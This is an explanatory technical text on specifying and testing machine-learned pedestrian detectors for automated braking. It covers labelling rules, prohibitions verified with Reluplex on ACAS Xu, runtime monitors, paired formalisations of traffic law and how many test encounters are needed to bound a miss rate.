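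Berry includes the context because the same software, with the same scores, can be acceptable in one use and dangerous in another. Suppose a program that finds stop signs searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a sign, and returns 400 images, of which 190 contain one. Its recall is 190/200 = 95 per cent and its precision is 190/400 = 47.5 per cent. That may be good enough for building a training set, because people can check 400 images and discard the wrong ones faster than they could search all 1,000. In a moving car, nobody has time to check, and so many false reports would lead to needless stops and rear-end collisions.

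Car software that matches human recall and precision could still cause more accidents than a person, because these averages don't show which signs are missed. Berry argues that it would cause no more, and that society could then accept it. A person may miss signs that are half hidden by a tree, while a network misses a few in plain view at busy junctions, and every car with that network misses the same ones. The reference labels also come from people, so a sign that all the experts overlook does not count as a miss for either people or the network. Berry guesses that human recall for stop signs is about 99 per cent, and says this needs testing. If people's recall for pedestrians were the same in whole encounters, their miss rate would be 10^-2, ten times the illustrative limit for the braking car's camera.

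His argument is strongest where the machine replaces a person, since the alternative to a poor system is to leave the task to people. The braking car still has a driver, so even a detector that detects less than a person would prevents some collisions that a driver alone would not, provided that drivers do not become less careful. But its false reports create a new danger by making the car brake when the driver would not have. For a backup system, the human standard is therefore easier to relax for misses than for false reports.

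### Examples and the labelling rule behind them

A labelled image specifies the required output, such as a box, for a single input. A labelling rule extends the requirement to every image that a person can judge. Berry counts the training data as part of the specification S, and adds that the environment assumptions must then include the claim that the data are true and representative. That claim cannot be proved and has to be settled with evidence about the roads where people drive. Berry also cites Kästner's view that assembling the data is requirements work, and that checking with the customer whether the data lead to the right behaviour is validation.

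The great advantage of examples is that people who cannot define a pedestrian can still point to one, and can argue about a particular picture. The rule nevertheless has to settle the cases on which they would disagree. Berry quotes a requirement from other researchers that the detector shall find "pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and on a wheelchair", and doubts that anyone could act on it. One difficulty is the word "scooter", which can mean a child's toy, an electric scooter, a motor scooter or a mobility scooter. An illustrative rule for the braking car could read as follows:

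1. Draw a box of the class "pedestrian" around every real person outdoors who is not inside a vehicle. Someone getting in or out counts as soon as one foot is outside.
2. Treat a person standing on a kick scooter or an electric scooter as a pedestrian, and add the tag "scooter". Give a person on a bicycle, moped or motorcycle the class "rider" instead.
3. Treat a person in a wheelchair or on a mobility scooter as a pedestrian, whoever or whatever moves it. Include the chair in the box and add the tag "wheelchair". Draw a separate box around anyone who is pushing.
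4. Do not draw a pedestrian box around a reflection, a poster or a statue. Mark the area with the tag "likeness". If the real person is in the image too, box only that person.
5. If the recording from one second before to one second after does not settle whether a figure is a real person, use the class "undecided" and send the image to the safety manager.

The tags let the team change its mind without labelling everything again. For example, it can later find the electric scooters and give them a separate class. The fifth instruction keeps doubtful figures out of the training and the score until somebody has made a decision about them. It is still unclear whether a person standing in an open doorway counts as "outdoors".

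The instruction on reflections has a less obvious weakness. The annotator can watch two seconds of video, but the detector receives a single image, in which a reflection in a shop window may look exactly like a person on the pavement. The correct label then depends on information that the image does not contain. The team can assign this task to the tracker, which uses the figure's movement, or accept some false reports.

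The rule for labelling pedestrians can change a detector's measured miss rate. An illustrative test set contains 10,000 people, 200 of them on electric scooters. The detector finds 9,700 of the other 9,800 people and 60 of the 200 scooter users. If scooter users count as pedestrians, it misses 240 of 10,000, or 2.4 per cent. If they do not, it misses 100 of 9,800, or 1.0 per cent, and its 60 detections of scooter users become false positives. Two suppliers can therefore quote different scores for the same network, and an assessor needs the labelling rule to compare them.

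A clear rule cannot make up for scenes missing from the data. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that no list of driving conditions is complete, since a car may meet a pedestrian even on a motorway.

### How perception engineers specify in practice

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in seven group sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. About nine in ten discussed how to break requirements down into more detailed ones. Some said they could often derive a rough accuracy for the perception system from a function of the car, but found it harder to derive requirements for the data and labels from that accuracy. One said he could not specify how precise the annotation must be without knowing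 how the software works. The requirement therefore passes to the developers, who translate it again, and something can be lost in each translation. Another could measure the sharpness of an image objectively but found no simple relationship between sharpness and a network's performance.

Several had given up on writing the requirements first. They started with a rough set, tested the car in simulation or on the road, and used the results to work out how they wanted it to behave. This is a sensible way to find what a specification has omitted, but it makes keeping a dated record of each target more important.

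Annotators struggled most with unusual cases. At one company that labelled whether another vehicle was in the car's own lane, nobody was sure how to label the vehicle while the car was changing lanes. One interviewee said that his team specified many classes in advance because it could not predict which ones it would need. Another described clients who sent a well-written requirement for a certain precision, along with recordings from which nobody could achieve it. A third asked whether 100 per cent recall would be good enough with only 50 per cent precision, which Berry would say depends on whether somebody can check the output.

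Habibullah and colleagues recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts. The shares are of participants who raised a topic, and don't measure how often the problem occurs. The study is good evidence that these difficulties exist in working companies, but an assessor cannot use it to determine how common they are or whether practice has improved since 2022.

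### Specifications from algorithms and data

Writing requirements by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to generate them. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) generate requirements from the conventional algorithms that a network is meant to replace. Their main example is video streaming, where a program chooses the picture quality of the next few seconds of video. They recorded the choices of two established algorithms and divided the possible inputs into small regions. They kept the regions in which there was at least one quality that neither algorithm chose, and merged neighbouring regions into rules. Under one rule, if only four to five seconds of video are buffered and recent downloads were slow, the network must choose one of the two lowest qualities.

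Chaudhary and colleagues derive their rules from two algorithms so that the rules do not copy the flaws of one. A rule allows whatever either algorithm did, so it still permits a mistake that only one of them makes, and it may require a mistake that both make. The rules also don't fully describe the algorithms they came from. On new recordings, one algorithm violated the rules in 13 per cent of the cases they covered. Chaudhary and colleagues call the rules guidance rather than strict requirements, since a network should be free to do better than the older algorithms. Pedestrian detection has no trusted conventional program from which to derive such rules, and the nearest substitute would be an older detector.

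*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) learns the rules from labelled data. It builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data at a value of one input until each group has similar labels. Each final group becomes a rule. If all inputs lie within the group's ranges, the output must be the label that most examples in the group have.

In one task, predicting the throughput of a mobile network from its last four values, Jin and colleagues could compare the learned rules with rules written by people. The human rules agreed with the data 89.6 per cent of the time where they applied, but they covered only 38.9 per cent of cases. The learned rules covered nearly all cases and agreed with the data 71.9 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues prefer the learned rules because their combined score is higher. That preference is doubtful for a safety requirement, because a wrong rule can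 force a correct neural network to change, while a missing rule leaves the case unspecified.

The method also comes with a statistical guarantee that is easy to misread. With N examples, the true accuracy of a rule is, with probability 1 − δ, at least its measured accuracy minus

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.55 percentage points. "Accuracy" here counts every example the rule does not apply to as a success, so a rule that applies to 1 per cent of inputs and is always wrong there is 99 per cent accurate. This is how, in a task with 4,096 input values, all the rules could pass the check on their guarantees while only 43 per cent of the cases they covered agreed with them. The formula also assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone saw the data, but the program measures accuracy on the same data it used to grow the tree. A small colour image has about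 37 times as many values as the hardest of these tasks, so the method is far from ready for a pedestrian detector that works on raw pixels.

Even a perfect method for learning rules would reproduce the mistakes in the labels it learns from. Suppose the braking team describes its images by a few features and learns rules from the labels. If annotators missed the person in 40 of 50 images that show someone under an umbrella at dusk, the majority label is "no pedestrian", and the generated rule requires the detector to report no pedestrian in such images. A detector trained on the same labels would probably satisfy the rule and pass verification despite its fault, while a better detector that reports the person would fail. Taking the labels from an older detector that misses people under umbrellas would have the same effect.

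Agreement between a network and a rule is therefore weak evidence when both come from the same data, as they did when Jin and colleagues used their rules to verify a network. Disagreement is more useful, as when those rules revealed that the network predicted a sharp fall in throughput after four rising values. For the umbrella, an experiment like that of Hu and colleagues would provide evidence that does not depend on the annotators, and the rule is wrong if most people recognise the figure in a fifth of a second.

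### Requirements drafted by foundation models

Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models trained on very broad data and used for many tasks. They can read a traffic code or an accident report and draft requirements from it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for this use and argue that engineers should treat each draft as a hypothesis. The model should write in a small formal language, so that conventional tools can check the draft before anyone relies on it. A system called TARGET translates traffic rules into such a language and then into driving scenarios for a simulator. Another, SAFE, builds scenarios from accident reports. A team would want drafts from both sources, because traffic rules describe how a car should behave and accident reports describe how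 things go wrong.

Zheng and colleagues recommend checking that a drafted specification has correct syntax and consistent types, that some system could satisfy it, that it is linked to a requirement of the whole system, and that it agrees with observed behaviour. If a draft conflicts with what the detector does, either one may be wrong, and a team that always corrects the draft ends up with a description of what the detector already does. The other checks find malformed, contradictory or unfounded requirements, but a draft can pass them all and still omit something. For example, a model given only the rules for zebra crossings may draft a sound requirement about pedestrians on crossings and nothing about people who cross elsewhere.

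A team that tests such a tool should therefore measure both the share of drafted requirements that are wrong and the share of necessary requirements that are missing. In an illustrative test, a model drafts 50 requirements and experts accept 45 of them. A second group, which has not seen the drafts, lists 75 requirements that the car needs, including those 45. The model got 10 per cent of its drafts wrong, but it missed 30 of the 75 necessary requirements, or 40 per cent. Reviewers who read only the drafts can remove the five wrong ones, just as Berry's checkers can discard images without a stop sign, but the drafts will not show them which 30 requirements are missing. Zheng and colleagues also recommend that each draft keep a record of its source, its assumptions and the checks it has passed, which would let an assessor see whether anyone has looked for omissions.

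## Stating what the function must never do, and combining both kinds of statement

A team can often name an output that would be wrong for a scene even when it cannot say which output is right. Although nobody on the braking project can describe a pedestrian in pixels, everyone agrees that the tracker should never report a pedestrian running at 90 km/h. A negative specification is a set of such statements about what the function must never do.

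### When a prohibition is easier to check

Jackson's second form of statement, "whenever c holds, do not permit e", is already a prohibition. For a learned function f, it becomes

for every input x: if x satisfies the precondition, then f(x) is not one of the forbidden outputs.

Checking a complete positive specification requires the correct output for each input, whereas checking a prohibition requires only the precondition and the list of forbidden outputs. For example, a short program can search thousands of hours of unlabeled recordings for cases where the function reported a pedestrian moving at 90 km/h. Each case is an error, because either there was no pedestrian or the speed was wrong, and the tester can count it without knowing which.

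Another prohibition follows from Salay and Czarnecki's necessary condition that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. If the condition is true, the car must never report anything taller as a pedestrian. Their sufficient condition, about legs, arms and a head, creates an obligation to report anything that meets it as a pedestrian. The two conditions don't determine whether the car should report an object that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

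A prohibition saves work when the tester can establish its precondition from quantities that are already available, and when it leaves the function more than one permitted output. "The detector must never miss a pedestrian" is worded as a prohibition but meets neither condition. The tester needs labels to know whether a pedestrian is present, and because the detector has only two possible answers, forbidding one amounts to requiring the other.

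### A prohibition for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, meets both conditions. A prototype uses neural networks to choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. *Reluplex* (2017) introduces a program of the same name that checks such networks, and tests the prototype against ten properties.

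The prototype has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, select one of 45 networks. The other five go into that network as numbers. One of the ten properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

| Input | Precondition | In everyday units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | about 460 to 550 metres |
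| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4 degrees of head-on |
| Aircraft's own speed | at least 980 feet per second | about 300 metres per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | about 290 metres per second |

The property forbids the output "clear of conflict" but does not prescribe any particular turn. The networks give each advisory a score, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen, so the property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score.

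Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition and produces the forbidden output. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every combination of distance, angle and speed in the table, including untested ones. The researchers proved the property for 42 of the 45 networks. They did not check the other three, which are for aircraft that would stay vertically apart for some time, where "clear of conflict" may be good advice.

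The search is hard because the solver must consider two cases for each neuron, which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of this prototype has 300 such neurons and therefore up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as the limit on earlier solvers. Reluplex puts off splitting a neuron into its two cases until it has to, and often never has to. This let it handle networks about ten times as large as earlier solvers could.

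When a property does not hold, the solver returns an input that violates it. For example, one of the ten properties requires a particular network to advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found a counterexample, which gives an engineer a specific encounter to examine and is more useful than a lower score on a test set.

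The proof about the head-on intruder is strong, but it proves a narrow property. At a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, the two aircraft cover the 1,500 to 1,800 feet between them in less than a second, so it is too late for a turn to help much. The property rules out an absurd answer in an emergency but does not establish that the network would have avoided the emergency. It also permits a turn towards the intruder's side. *Reluplex* uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so the proof holds only if rounding errors did not hide a counterexample.

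A positive specification for the same networks is much harder to write. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) plotted the inputs that belong to "weak left" in one kind of head-on encounter. These inputs form an irregular shape, which Geng and colleagues consider impractical to define by hand. A prohibition can avoid defining that shape by covering only a simple box of inputs where one answer is plainly wrong.

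### Why pixels do not allow the same form

At most ten bounds describe a box in five dimensions, and an aviation expert can read each one and object to it. Salay and Czarnecki ask that a specification have a formally defined meaning and allow a computer to draw inferences from it. The precondition for the head-on intruder meets both criteria.

Engineers can also write bounds for the pixels of an image, but these bounds do not describe anything that matters on the road. Suppose they take a photograph of a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and allow each colour value to vary by two levels. The images within these bounds include slightly noisier copies of the photograph. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of values change by far more than two levels, so the new image falls outside the bounds. Widening the bounds to include it would also admit images that show no pedestrian.

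Formal work on image networks has therefore mostly used small neighbourhoods. For a reference image x whose correct class is j, the network's score for j must be higher than its score for any other class i throughout the neighbourhood:

F_j(x′) − F_i(x′) > 0 for every i ≠ j and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The second condition means that no value in x′ differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε. This forbids the network from changing its answer because of tiny disturbances. The prohibition is reasonable and can expose networks that a carefully altered image would fool. However, someone has to supply the right class for x. If an annotator labels the figure under the umbrella as background, a successful proof guarantees that the detector also ignores the figure in every slightly altered copy.

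Geng and colleagues call this practice "data as specification" and show how little it covers, even for ACAS Xu. In their example, the neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23 per cent of the "weak left" region. They propose describing a region by which neurons are active and which are inactive for its inputs. A solver can then try to prove that every input with this pattern gets the same answer. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36 per cent of it, and removing neurons that the proof did not need raised this to 32.43 per cent.

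That is a large improvement, but it still leaves two-thirds of the region uncovered. The pattern is also specific to one trained network. Retraining can change what each neuron responds to, so engineers would have to learn and prove a new pattern. More seriously, people cannot compare a list of active neurons with what they intended, as they can with a distance in feet. Geng and colleagues estimated such patterns for VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, but could not verify them because current solvers cannot handle a network that large.

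The braking team can still write prohibitions about physical quantities for the tracker and the braking decision, which work with positions and speeds. For instance, the team can prove that the braking program never withholds a command when a tracked path meets the car's path. The proof covers everything that happens after the detector reports a pedestrian.

### Monitors that enforce a limit

Engineers can also enforce a prohibition while the car is driving. A runtime monitor checks whether the system is about to violate a limit and, if so, triggers a corrective action. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), stresses that monitors should be simple, since a monitor has to be more reliable than the component it checks.

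The introductory example is a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers turn this into a limit that a monitoring program can check by comparing the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The robot stops if the obstacle is too close. The monitor does not need to distinguish people from other obstacles, and it works even if the robot's planning software has failed.

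A similar monitor for the braking car might apply the brakes whenever a tracked pedestrian is within the stopping distance and the braking program has not braked. It would catch a fault in the braking program. But if the detector misses the pedestrian under the umbrella, the tracker has no path for that pedestrian, and the monitor and the braking program both receive data showing an empty road. Ferreira and colleagues find that traditional monitors often assume the output of perception is correct.

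The monitor could always enforce its limit and still leave the car almost as dangerous as before. Suppose that in a million encounters, the detector misses 1,000 pedestrians and the braking program fails to respond to 10 of those it does report. A perfect monitor of the braking program would reduce the failures from 1,010 to 1,000, or by about 1 per cent.

Connecting the monitor to a separate laser removes this dependence on the camera but brings back the problem of the cardboard box, for which the car should not brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with emergency braking, where the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal is not enough to distinguish the two. The camera's pixels contain the information, but extracting it takes another learned function, which can also be wrong.

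Other monitors check the detector itself by examining the image before it reaches the network, the activity inside the network, or the network's output. An output monitor for the braking car could enforce the rule that a tracked pedestrian within 15 metres must never vanish from the output between one image and the next. This would catch a detector that labels the same figure a pedestrian in one image and a road sign in the next. It would not help the person under the umbrella, because the detector never drew a box around that person.

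A network can be wrong with high confidence, so its own score is not a reliable warning of errors, and many researchers instead try to detect images that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues object that some unusual images are harmless and some familiar-looking ones are dangerous. They want to judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches. For example, a detector trained on summer images may still handle most winter coats well, and an alarm for every coat would then be a nuisance. The same detector may overlook a child in an ordinary daylight image, and a monitor that only looks for unusual images may not raise an alarm.

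What the car can do after an alarm depends on the cause. If raindrops have blurred the image, a second sensor may supply a better one. If a dog crosses the road and the network has no class for dogs, cleaning the image will not produce the right answer, so Ferreira and colleagues advise against a reaction that depends on the network giving the right answer. The reaction also has to be tolerable when the alarm is false. If a monitor raises a false alarm for 2 per cent of images, a car processing 20 images a second will get one every 2.5 seconds on average. Braking hard each time would recreate the second hazard, and switching off emergency braking each time would leave it unavailable for most of the drive.

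### The car that never moves

A specification needs positive requirements as well as prohibitions, because the easiest way to comply with prohibitions alone is to do nothing. A parked car with its engine off is useless, but it satisfies nearly every prohibition a safety team could write, such as those against running people over or tailgating.

Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, use four rules for a simulated car that exclude this solution. The car should avoid collisions, keep clear of obstacles, not brake unnecessarily and make progress. Each rule gives a drive a score of zero if the car complied and a higher score the more severe the violation. These illustrative drives show how the rules balance one another:

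| What the car does | Collisions | Clearance | Unnecessary braking | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | complies | complies | complies | violates |
| Never brakes | violates | violates | complies | complies |
| Brakes for every shadow | complies | complies | violates | violates |

A pedestrian detector that never reports anyone is like the parked car. It never reports a pedestrian who is too tall or too fast, and it meets every limit on false reports, so only the limit on its miss rate rules it out. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image meets that limit but fails the one on false reports. An assessor can test a specification with deliberately useless detectors like these, because if one passes, the specification lacks a requirement.

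Fan and colleagues used the scores to train an object detector, so that it would learn from mistakes according to their effect on the car's driving. In simulation, the detectors trained this way did better on safety than the original ones. The simulator calculated the scores from the true positions of every car and pedestrian, which a monitor on the road doesn't have. Fan and colleagues also assumed that the rest of the car would break none of the four rules if it had perfect perception, which is a strong assumption for a real vehicle.

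Once a specification contains obligations as well as prohibitions, they can conflict. One rule might require the braking car to brake fully when a pedestrian's path meets the car's, and another might forbid full braking when a vehicle is less than 5 metres behind. With a pedestrian ahead and a lorry close behind, the car cannot obey both. In general, the rules "if a, then b" and "if c, then d" conflict when a and c can occur together but b and d cannot. A program can search for such pairs if the rules are written in a suitable logic, but people have to decide which rule takes priority.

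The rulebook method that Fan and colleagues adapted normally ranks its rules by importance, but they left the rules unranked. If engineers then add up the scores, a car may gain more from steady progress than it loses by passing too close to a cyclist. If the rules are ranked with collisions first, no amount of progress can make up for a collision.

### One traffic rule, written twice

A rule can also be too vague for a single formula. The German road traffic act requires drivers to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead that is "generally" large enough for them to stop behind it, even if it brakes suddenly. "Generally" admits exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic, and lawyers cannot list them all. Westhofen and colleagues wanted the system to interpret traffic rules as lawyers do, so they wrote the rule twice, once to detect when it is certainly satisfied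 and once to detect when it is certainly violated. In the terms used here, these are a positive and a negative specification, though they speak of "safe satisfaction" and "safe violation".

They enclose the undefined word between two conditions that they can define:

generallyₛ ⇒ generally ⇒ generallyₙ

The arrow means "implies". The condition generallyₛ is sufficient, so wherever it holds, the distance rule certainly applies. The condition generallyₙ is necessary, so wherever it fails, the rule certainly does not apply. For two vehicles f₁ and f₂, their partial definitions are:

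- generallyₙ: neither vehicle belongs to a convoy.
- generallyₛ: neither vehicle belongs to a convoy, and f₁ is travelling faster than 10 m/s.

The two versions of the traffic rule are then

sat: for all vehicles f₁ and f₂, preceding(f₁, f₂) ∧ generallyₙ(f₁, f₂) ⇒ enough_distance(f₁, f₂)

vio: for some vehicles f₁ and f₂, preceding(f₁, f₂) ∧ generallyₛ(f₁, f₂) ∧ ¬enough_distance(f₁, f₂)

where ¬ means "not". To certify compliance, the first formula demands enough distance wherever the rule might apply. To report a violation, the second demands too little distance in a situation where the rule certainly applies. Both err on the side of saying nothing.

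Now suppose three cars are each too close to the vehicle ahead and travelling at the same speed as it. The equal speeds avoid a small ambiguity, since preceding(f₁, f₂) does not make clear which vehicle is in front and therefore whose speed counts.

| Car | generallyₙ | generallyₛ | sat | vio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a convoy | false | false | true | false | Certainly compliant |
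| Outside a convoy, at 20 m/s | true | true | false | true | Certain violation |
| Outside a convoy, at 5 m/s | true | false | false | false | Undecided |

The third car may be moving off at a traffic light, where a short gap is normal, or it may be driving slowly behind a van for no good reason. The formulas do not distinguish the two cases. With a single formula, the engineers would have had to classify the car as compliant or not, and a reader would have taken the result as a statement of the law.

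The same method works for the distance itself. Westhofen and colleagues point out that the minimum stopping distance depends on the road surface, the tyres, the weather and the temperature, so they could define it only in part. In an illustrative case, two cars travel at 20 m/s and the driver behind takes one second to react. The car in front can slow by 8 m/s every second. If the car behind can do the same, it needs a gap of 20 metres. If wet tyres limit it to 6 m/s every second, it needs

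20 · 1 + 20² / (2 · 6) − 20² / (2 · 8) ≈ 28.3 metres.

When nobody knows the state of the tyres, a gap of 30 metres is certainly enough, 15 metres is certainly too little, and 24 metres may or may not be enough. The formula for compliance should therefore use 28.3 metres, and the formula for violation should use 20 metres.

Writing a rule twice also allows a check that a single formula does not. Because generallyₛ has to imply generallyₙ, no scene may satisfy the first and fail the second. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of an engineer who forgets the convoy and defines generallyₛ only as travelling faster than 10 m/s. A convoy at 20 m/s with short gaps would then be both certainly compliant and certainly in violation. A program can find this contradiction without further information about traffic law.

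This check cannot find a mistake that leaves the two formulas consistent. Read literally, the definitions of both conditions exclude any pair of vehicles in which at least one belongs to a convoy. A driver outside the convoy who tailgates its last lorry would therefore count as certainly compliant, although the convoy's exception is hardly meant for him. The published definitions are partial and illustrative, so the full study may have handled this case. The example still shows that "certainly" in such a specification holds only if the definitions are right, so a lawyer has to test them on awkward examples.

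### How much of the traffic law this method reached

The formula for the safe distance comes from a larger project, which Westhofen and colleagues carried out with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company. They identified more than 160 rules in the German road traffic act as relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them, or 69 per cent. Another 26 per cent define terms, 4 per cent are explanations, and the remainder set priorities between rules.

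Of the formalised rules, 62 per cent (about 69) are complete, which is some 43 per cent of all the relevant rules. The other 42 or so depend on terms that the project could define only in part or not at all. Fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms were of this kind, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. Such a small share of the terms left more than a third of the formalised rules incomplete, presumably because so many traffic rules depend on words like "generally" and "endanger".

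About half of the 600 terms are what the project calls observable entities, such as "vehicle" and "in front of", which the researchers left to the car's perception. A rule can therefore count as completely formalised even though a learned function still has to decide what a vehicle is. The researchers checked 26 of the rules on simulated traffic, for both compliance and violation, but they took these entities from the simulator's records, so the tests did not include perception errors.

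The percentages also count rules, whereas a carmaker would need to know how often those rules give a clear result in actual driving. A rule with one vague term may be undecided in a few unusual situations a year or in every traffic jam. To find out, a team would have to run both formulas on recordings of ordinary traffic and measure how often neither gives a result. Even so, the study is good evidence that engineers and lawyers can put a large part of a real legal text into this form and say exactly where they stopped.

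The braking team could write its requirement in the same way. The detector must report every person who has a foot on the carriageway in the car's path. It must not report a pedestrian when there is nobody within 10 metres of that path. Neither statement covers a person waiting at the kerb, because the team has not yet decided whether the detector should report them. Checking the statements still requires labels, because they refer to people rather than pixels, but the annotators no longer have to agree on the kerb cases before testing can begin.

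### What to do in the undecided region

The team must then decide how to treat scenes that neither statement covers. It can ask an expert, refine the terms, restrict the domain or make the car act cautiously, and the best choice depends on why the scene is undecided.

**Refining the terms** moves scenes out of the undecided region by adding detail. For the car at 5 m/s, lawyers might agree that the exception for moving off ends ten seconds after a standstill. A car that has been crawling along for a minute would then violate the rule. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic does not clearly define how large a safe distance is, so *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, supplies a definition with a formal proof. Such a proof can establish that a checking program matches the definition, but not that a court would accept the definition.

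Exceptions are a common reason for refining a rule. In the workshop volume of Borges and colleagues, Bhuiyan, Governatori and others translate Queensland's overtaking rules into a logic in which a specific rule can override a general one. They note that a vehicle can hardly follow a phrase such as "can safely overtake" as written. They identify the basic terms, the duties and permissions, and the if-then structure by hand before writing the logic, so each refinement still depends on how a person interprets the text.

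More detail helps with some kinds of doubt more than others. Measuring the tyres' grip can settle whether 24 metres is enough, but not what "generally" means. Westhofen and colleagues also separate doubts about facts by their origin. Engineers may have left the weather out of the model, a rain sensor may give an uncertain reading, or the grip may vary at random, in which case the car can only estimate a probability. A better sensor reduces the second kind of doubt, but it doesn't help if the model leaves out rain.

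**Restricting the domain** means not operating where the specification is undecided. An automated car could follow other vehicles only above 10 m/s (36 km/h), where the distance rule is settled for vehicles outside convoys. If the braking car, which works from 10 to 60 km/h, adopted the same limit, it would lose just over half of its speed range and many of the streets where people cross. The car can recognise this speed boundary because it measures its own speed reliably, but it may not be able to tell whether the lorries ahead form a convoy.

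**Acting cautiously** means choosing a behaviour that is acceptable under every reading. The car at 5 m/s can drop back until it has enough distance. This delays it by a few seconds, but it then complies with the rule whether or not the exception for slow traffic applies. The option only works if such a behaviour exists. If the braking car has a figure of unclear status ahead and a lorry close behind, full braking may cause one accident and carrying on may cause another. A warning tone or gentle braking may reduce both risks, but the team has to specify that response in advance and test it, because "be cautious" is vague.

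**Asking an expert** works for doubts that only a decision can settle. In law, the word "generally" means that somebody has to judge each case. This is impossible in a moving car and slow in a test programme, where Westhofen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to show a lawyer every run. The paired formulas reduce the lawyer's work. In an illustrative test of 10,000 simulated drives, 9,200 satisfy sat and so comply, 500 satisfy vio and so break the rule, and the lawyer judges the remaining 300. At ten minutes per drive, that takes 50 hours instead of nearly 1,700. If the team records the lawyer's reasons, it can turn repeated answers into new definitions.

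Until the lawyer has finished, we know only that between 500 and 800 of the 10,000 drives violate the rule, a rate of 5 to 8 per cent. A team that reports only the 5 per cent has counted every undecided drive as compliant. It could also lower that figure without improving the car, by adding conditions to generallyₛ until vio classifies almost no drives as violations. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of undecided drives as well as the number of violations, and compare both with the figures from before the last change to the definitions.

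## Testing what the function does against what was intended

The braking team now has a limit on the miss rate, a labelling rule and a few prohibitions to test the detector against. A test compares the detector's output with an expected output that the testers take from the specification, so a gap in the specification is usually a gap in the test too.

Testers will not look for umbrellas if nobody listed them among the conditions to cover. Recording ordinary traffic helps, because people carry umbrellas whether or not anyone listed them. But more recordings do not correct errors in the expected output. If the labelling guide leaves out people climbing out of cars, annotators mark them as background, and the test counts the detector as correct when it fails to detect them.

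Several networks trained for the same task may agree even where the specification has a gap, so comparing them may not reveal it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models that write computer programs. The researchers gave the models incomplete task descriptions and collected ten programs for each. On one benchmark, all ten programs behaved alike for between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of the incomplete tasks, so comparing them did not show that anything was missing.

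### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the detector misses a share p of pedestrians, and each encounter is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n, the expression that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use for a run of successes. The team wants a test that a detector at the limit p₀ would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

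(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p₀), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀).

For p₀ = 10^-3 this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 encounters. Because ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀, 3/p₀ is a good approximation.

| Limit on the miss rate | Encounters needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 299 |
| 10^-3 | 2,995 |
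| 10^-4 | 29,956 |
| 10^-5 | 299,572 |

The limits of 10^-3 and 10^-4 are derived from the hazard for a camera used with a radar, and 10^-5 is the limit for a camera used alone.

"95 per cent confidence" here means that a detector that violates the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, not that a detector that passes has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this classical kind of statement with a Bayesian one, which gives the probability that the detector meets the limit but needs a prior belief about the failure rate. Suppose suppliers offer 100 detectors, of which 90 miss just over one pedestrian in 1,000 and ten miss one in 10,000. On average, about 4.5 of the 90 and 7.4 of the ten would complete 2,995 encounters without a miss, so nearly four in ten of the detectors that pass would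 violate the limit.

Even a good detector can fail this test. One that misses only one pedestrian in 10,000 has a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in 2,995 encounters. If the team allows one miss, it needs about 4,740 encounters for the same confidence, and the good detector's chance of passing rises from 74 to 92 per cent. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) chooses sample sizes that give a sufficiently good perception system at least an 80 per cent chance of passing. The team has to fix the permitted number of misses before it starts. If it extends the test each time the detector fails, the 5 per cent figure no longer holds.

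### Encounters that depend on one another

The formula counts encounters, not images. At 20 images a second, the car records 2,995 images in two and a half minutes, and they could all show the same pedestrian.

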